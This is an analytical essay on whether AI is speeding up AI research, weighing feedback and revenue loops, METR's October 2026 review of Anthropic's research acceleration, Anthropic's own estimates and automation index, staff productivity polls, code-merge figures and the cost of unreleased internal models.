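There is some evidence that better algorithms raise many abilities at once. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen by a nearly constant amount with each doubling of training compute, over a very wide range. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that the superelasticity for capability as a whole is close to zero, so the gains aren't fading. But an index made of benchmarks mainly measures work that someone has found a way to score, so it could keep rising steadily even if progress on harder-to-score work slowed.

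An AI that could only optimise algorithms might still discover a method with much wider uses. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a training method that needs very few examples and keeps updating the model while people use it. A model trained this way could learn a company's accounting practices from a small set of records, so the lack of training data for office work would matter much less. The researchers also expect that AI could help design the training environments where models practise new skills.

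However, research agents may be good at raising benchmark scores without ever making a breakthrough of that kind. The loop would then keep producing better optimisers of algorithms and little else. Chan and colleagues add that progress in fields such as biology may depend on feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive than in AI research.

Naam expects AI to become superhuman in areas where a machine can generate endless problems and check its own answers, but he doesn't think this means it will have superhuman judgement elsewhere. Even the strongest models need far more training data than people do, have trouble learning from experience and fail at some tasks that people find easy.

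How far the gains spread probably depends on the kind of improvement the AI finds. A faster kernel makes every model that uses it cheaper to run but doesn't give any of them a new ability. A new set of mathematics problems mostly improves mathematics. A better way of learning from a few examples could improve almost everything. The documented gains from AI so far are mostly efficiency improvements, such as faster kernels and better settings, which lower costs generally. They give more reason to expect that AI research will lower the cost of existing abilities than that it will create the missing ones.

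Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capability is more likely to accelerate in the near term than broad capability. They describe a possible world in which AI solves long-standing problems in mathematics and helps find new materials through computational chemistry, while progress in messier fields remains slow. Even this would affect the economy, though much less evenly than a general acceleration would.

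### The missing income

Besides the feedback loop through better algorithms, AI companies benefit from a second kind of feedback, in which better models bring in more money to buy more chips. The chips can train larger models, run more experiments or run more AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues add these loops to the first one, and acceleration is again self-sustaining if the total exceeds one. Chips that a company buys with its own earnings no longer count as an outside input.

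A system that is too expensive for general work brings in little revenue of its own. To see how much this might matter, suppose a company's revenue triples with every 16-point improvement in its models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or grows about 7 percent per point. Suppose also that its chip purchases rise in proportion to revenue, and that experiments and AI labour together make up two-thirds of research effort. The table uses the generous estimate of 0.56 for the research loop.

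| Loop | Used only for AI research | Also sold for general work |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves algorithms | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Revenue buys chips for training | 0 | 0.45 |
| Revenue buys chips for research | 0 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.56 | 1.31 |

In this example, the total passes the threshold only with income from general work. That result depends on how much of the revenue growth comes from better models. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but some of that growth came from new customers and better products built around the models. If better models accounted for only half of the growth in the example, the two revenue loops would add 0.37 instead of 0.75, and the total would be 0.94, below the threshold.

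The revenue loops are also slower. A company can start using a better algorithm almost at once, but new chips need factories, power and data centres. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. One company can often buy more chips without much effect on their price, but if all AI companies do so at once, they compete for the same supply. Across the economy, the loop is still weak. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

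The zeros in the table are too low for most real companies, because a system can raise revenue without doing any work for customers. A company can use it to train a smaller model to sell, or to make existing products cheaper to run. The income depends on how much of the expensive system's ability transfers to those products. A company with no cheaper products to improve would need another source of money.

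AI might also improve chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes separate feedback loops through software, chip technology and chip production, and argues that the two chip loops could still cause an acceleration if the software loop were too weak. Chip designers are expensive too, so the $500-an-hour system might be worth using for some of their work. But a better design is useful only after someone has paid to manufacture it, and expanding production takes new factories as well as better software.

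Investors can supply the missing money, since, as Cunningham and colleagues note, AI companies fund most of their spending from outside investment rather than current revenue. If investors respond to progress in AI research by providing more money, a company can buy more chips long before its best system is cheap enough for offices. Whether they keep investing depends on what they expect the company to earn later, and if its AI is worth the price only for AI research, the company will have only better AI to sell.

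## What the speed-up inside AI companies shows

If AI is already speeding up AI research, the evidence should be in a company's internal records, such as unreleased models' scores, the compute used for each training run and the money spent on AI agents. Outsiders rarely see these records, but METR spent 11 weeks examining them at Anthropic in autumn 2026.

### METR's review of Anthropic

METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took about two and a half full-time staff, who held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models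 itself.

Most but not all of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Most of the evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR calls AECI. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Its main estimate is that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions varies give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well.

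METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. If so, yearly progress from other sources must have more than doubled. Suppose that 5 of the original 10 points a year came from more training compute and 5 from better algorithms and data. If compute still adds 5 points a year, reaching 20 points a year requires 15 from algorithms and data, three times as many as before.

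METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. According to the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, part of the reasoning is that the speed-up seems to begin around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but they don't explain why it has lasted. Several researchers also said that AI had made their own area much faster. One told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Researchers interviewed by Forethought expected this kind of gain from faster coding.

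However, another researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. The cause matters for the strong conclusion because new staff are an outside input. If hiring caused most of the speed-up, progress would stop getting faster when the company stopped growing.

### Objections to the doubling

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd had already considered several explanations for a jump in Anthropic's scores in May 2026, after Mythos Preview appeared. Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals, or it might have made an unusually large increase in training compute that it could not keep repeating. At the time, Todd did not think the jump came from researchers becoming more productive.

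Toby Ord makes a similar point about METR's estimate. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs tend to bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The scores of the newer unreleased models weaken this objection because they make a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

METR also gets 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Anthropic may have been slower than its rivals before October 2025, which would make its later progress look faster by comparison. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies', in which case the comparison understates its progress. It isn't clear from the data which is right.

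Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the scores were only the part that Anthropic left in the public version. That may be true, but outsiders can't check it, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure what it shows overall.

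Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR also disclosed, as possible concerns, that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities, and that one member of the METR team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during or before the work. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's contribution.

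### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic had given a lower figure in its public risk report in August, where it said that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97.

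A twofold speed-up matters because Anthropic uses it as a warning threshold. Once AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one, the company plans to have much stronger security and monitoring in place. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

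Anthropic published further estimates in its system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says its own figure is higher because it includes unreleased Anthropic models.

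| Estimate | Basis | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public report, August | Effect of AI on research | Less than 2 |
| METR's calculation from the private report | One of Anthropic's indicators | 1.97 |
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 card, September | Anthropic's own estimate | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 card | Anthropic's own estimate, without the newest internal models | 1.7 |
| METR, October | AECI, including unreleased models | 1.9 |
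| METR, October | Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Ord | AECI, allowing for the larger Mythos run | 1.4 |
| METR, October | Overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2 |

Part of the disagreement comes from timing, since the August report concerned models that existed in July and METR was describing October. In addition, METR's doubling is the total change in the pace of progress from all causes, whereas Anthropic's threshold counts only the part that comes from AI. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has made it about 1.8 times as fast, slightly below the threshold. With the same share, AI alone would make progress 2.6 times as fast if the total speed-up were 3, and 1.24 times as fast if it were 1.3.

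80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic has since changed its position. In a later filing for its stock market listing, the company said it had crossed the threshold, based on the current pace and on what it expected from its next models. Because that judgement depends partly on future models, it isn't a measurement of past progress. But METR and Anthropic now agree that AI makes a large difference to the pace of Anthropic's research, and even the sceptical figure of 1.4 would be consistent with a substantial contribution from AI.

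### How much of the work AI does

Companies also measure AI's part in research by the kind of work they can hand over to it. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", meaning Claude does the work from start to finish while people supervise. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that this share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so an error in how Claude judges research could affect the whole index.

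Even an accurate figure for the share of work AI does is hard to convert into a speed-up. Under Amdahl's law, if AI did 26 percent of a fixed amount of work instantly and left the rest unchanged, research would go 1.35 times as fast. For research to go twice as fast, most of the gain would have to come from AI helping people with the other 74 percent. Anthropic's staff similarly told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and does not yet make the most important contributions on its own.

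The share can also rise without AI replacing any human work. Suppose researchers do 100 units of work a month, then have Claude run another 35 units of experiments that they would have skipped before. Claude now leads 26 percent of the total, although people do as much as they did before. Whether research speeds up depends on how useful the extra experiments are.

Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from the index that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But a six-month trend is weak evidence of when AI will take over the hardest parts, because the first quarter of the work that AI takes over probably includes many tasks with clear goals and easily checked results, while the last quarter probably includes choosing research questions.

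In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the system and set the company's research priorities. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI defined the milestone itself and judged that it had reached it. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. These interventions add labour costs to each success, as expensive checking does. Ramez Naam, who considers today's feedback loop too weak to sustain itself, reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat in 2026. If he is right, OpenAI's use of agents grew rapidly without a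 matching gain in the agents' ability to do such tasks.

### What staff report and what code counts show

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR does. In informal Slack polls, their average estimate was that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treats the results as very weak evidence.

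A twelvefold gain for individuals could be consistent with a doubling for the company. In the earlier formula, multiplying labour by 12 while experimental compute stays the same multiplies research effort by 12^a, where a is the weight of labour. The result is 3.5 if a is one-half and 2.3 if it is one-third. A doubling would need a weight of about 0.28. The poll shows why a researcher's impression of working much faster is a poor measure of a company's progress, but it doesn't show that the weight is 0.28, because the figure of 12 may be far too high.

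Other surveys give lower figures. METR's *Featured Research* reports a median gain of 1.4 to 2 times, based on 349 answers from technical workers. METR gives reasons to be sceptical of a gain that large. The survey covers AI from early 2026, before the models in the October poll existed, and its respondents could not use Anthropic's internal models. The gap between the two surveys therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's staff exaggerate more than other people.

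Anthropic's developers also merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's warning that this "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The fourfold gain that its staff reported for Mythos Preview was the median of 130 answers to a March survey, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

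Kwa (2026) argues that the eightfold increase still implies that coding agents more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic can achieve. He assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as it was before 2025, and that researchers divide their time sensibly between coding and other work. Kwa stresses that this is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree.

In a simple version of such a model, the answer depends on how much of research used to be coding. Suppose that share was s, and that eight times the code raises a researcher's output by a factor of 8^s. Output then rises 2.8-fold if coding was half of the work, 2-fold if it was a third, and 1.5-fold if it was a fifth. All of Kwa's own models give more than 2, but this version does so only if coding was more than a third of the work.

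A commenter on Kwa's post raises the possibility of a bottleneck. If work other than coding took half of a researcher's time, each project needed a fixed amount of both, and no code went to waste, then even instant coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold increase means that at least one of these conditions is false. Either the other work isn't a strict bottleneck, or researchers now write a lot of code they wouldn't have bothered with before. Another commenter describes the second case, in which people test more product ideas because code is easier to write, but find good ones "about as often as before". Much of the extra code would then add little to progress.

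METR's interviews contain some support for both views. Trying ten ideas instead of one is useful if it turns up a good idea that nobody would otherwise have tested, but code from the other nine also adds to the count of merged code if researchers keep it. The code figures therefore show that coding now takes much less effort at Anthropic, but the effect on research remains uncertain.

### Whether these systems are too expensive for other work

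We can't infer an AI's price from this evidence, which only concerns how much it speeds up work. In the earlier example of a company with 1,000 researchers and $5 billion of research compute, research effort would double once AI labour cost about $180 an hour, assuming that labour and experiments matter equally. With about $14 billion of compute for the same staff, it would double even at $500 an hour. So a company with enough chips could get Anthropic's result with either a cheap or an expensive system.

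Anthropic's sales are more informative, and they suggest that its models are cheap enough for a lot of ordinary work. Its revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of this, $16.3 billion came in the first half, which leaves about $16.9 billion for the third quarter. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reports that over half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September.

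These figures tell us more about how widely companies use AI than about how deeply they use it. At $20 an hour, $100,000 buys 5,000 hours, roughly what two and a half full-time employees work in a year. In a company with tens of thousands of employees, a few teams of programmers could account for that spending. AI could also bring in high revenue while being too expensive for most tasks, as long as customers buy it for the tasks where it is cheap.

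Anthropic probably did not achieve its sales by using investors' money to sell its models far below cost. Its operating loss in the first half of 2026 was $693 million, about 4 percent of revenue, so prices about 4 percent higher would have covered the loss if customers had bought just as much. Its net loss was much larger, at $80.7 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge that grew with the value of the company's shares.

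The newest models give a more direct comparison. Anthropic built Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, both released on 9 November, on the same underlying model, according to Observer. Fable is for general use, while organisations that want Mythos must pass a check for work in cybersecurity or biomedical research. Because they share a model, the two probably cost about the same to run, so cost is unlikely to be why fewer customers can use Mythos.

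Ordinary offices could still afford a much more expensive model. In May, Todd cited evidence that Mythos cost about five times as much as earlier models. The agents in Anthropic's August study of alignment failures ran on Opus 4.8 and cost about $4 an hour in inference. An agent five times as expensive would cost $20 an hour, still less than the office worker's $50. Failed attempts and checking would add to that, but the model would have to cost well over $20 an hour before it became too expensive for every office task it could do well.

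General sales also help pay for the research. Anthropic's filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. At its third-quarter rate, the company's revenue would be about $68 billion a year. It also has investors' money, including the $84.6 billion it expected to receive from its share sales. A developer with no general customers would have to raise the whole sum from investors.

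According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the core of Anthropic's business plan is to "close the loop", the company's term for having AI improve AI. The revenue and the research therefore support each other. This is much closer to the example in which a company also sells its system for general work than to the one in which the system only does AI research.

### Stronger models that stay inside

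Anthropic's unreleased models are the best candidates for systems that only AI research can use. METR calls three of them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Staff were using at least one of these models when they reported a twelvefold gain, so part of the speed-up came from models no customer could buy.

Timing explains at least some of this. Before releasing a model, a developer has to test it, prepare it for customers and find enough chips to serve it, but its own researchers can start using it as soon as it works. Model 4 had finished training only weeks before METR's review ended, so the fact that it wasn't yet on sale isn't evidence that it was expensive to run. Model 2 had been ready for about three months, a delay that is harder to explain by preparation alone.

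Safety concerns could explain a longer delay. Anthropic already restricts Mythos for this reason, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to improve AI more slowly. If a company releases models more slowly but keeps using them in its own research, the gap between what its staff can use and what customers can buy widens, and lower prices would not close it.

Cost may still explain why some of these models were not sold. If Anthropic later sold Model 2 unchanged at a price ordinary customers would pay, that would suggest it had held the model back because of timing or safety. If it sold only smaller models trained on Model 2's output, high running costs would be a more likely explanation, although Anthropic might also do this to keep its strongest model from rivals.

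A model can also be expensive because of how a company uses it. Peter Wildeford, an AI forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do. His number is a loose impression, but OpenAI's heaviest users were already spending more than $7,000 a day on inference at list prices. An Anthropic researcher told METR in an interview that promising directions had emerged "because people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

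Suppose each idea takes 20 hours of agent time at $20 an hour, and one in ten leads to an improvement that a researcher would have needed 10 hours to find. The ten attempts cost $4,000, or $400 for each hour of the researcher's work replaced. That is too much to pay for work an office worker can do for $50 an hour, but just worth paying to replace a researcher who costs $500 an hour. The same model can therefore be cheap for an office where one attempt is enough but expensive for a laboratory that needs ten. Anthropic's records of what its agents spend, which METR saw, could show how often agents are used this way.
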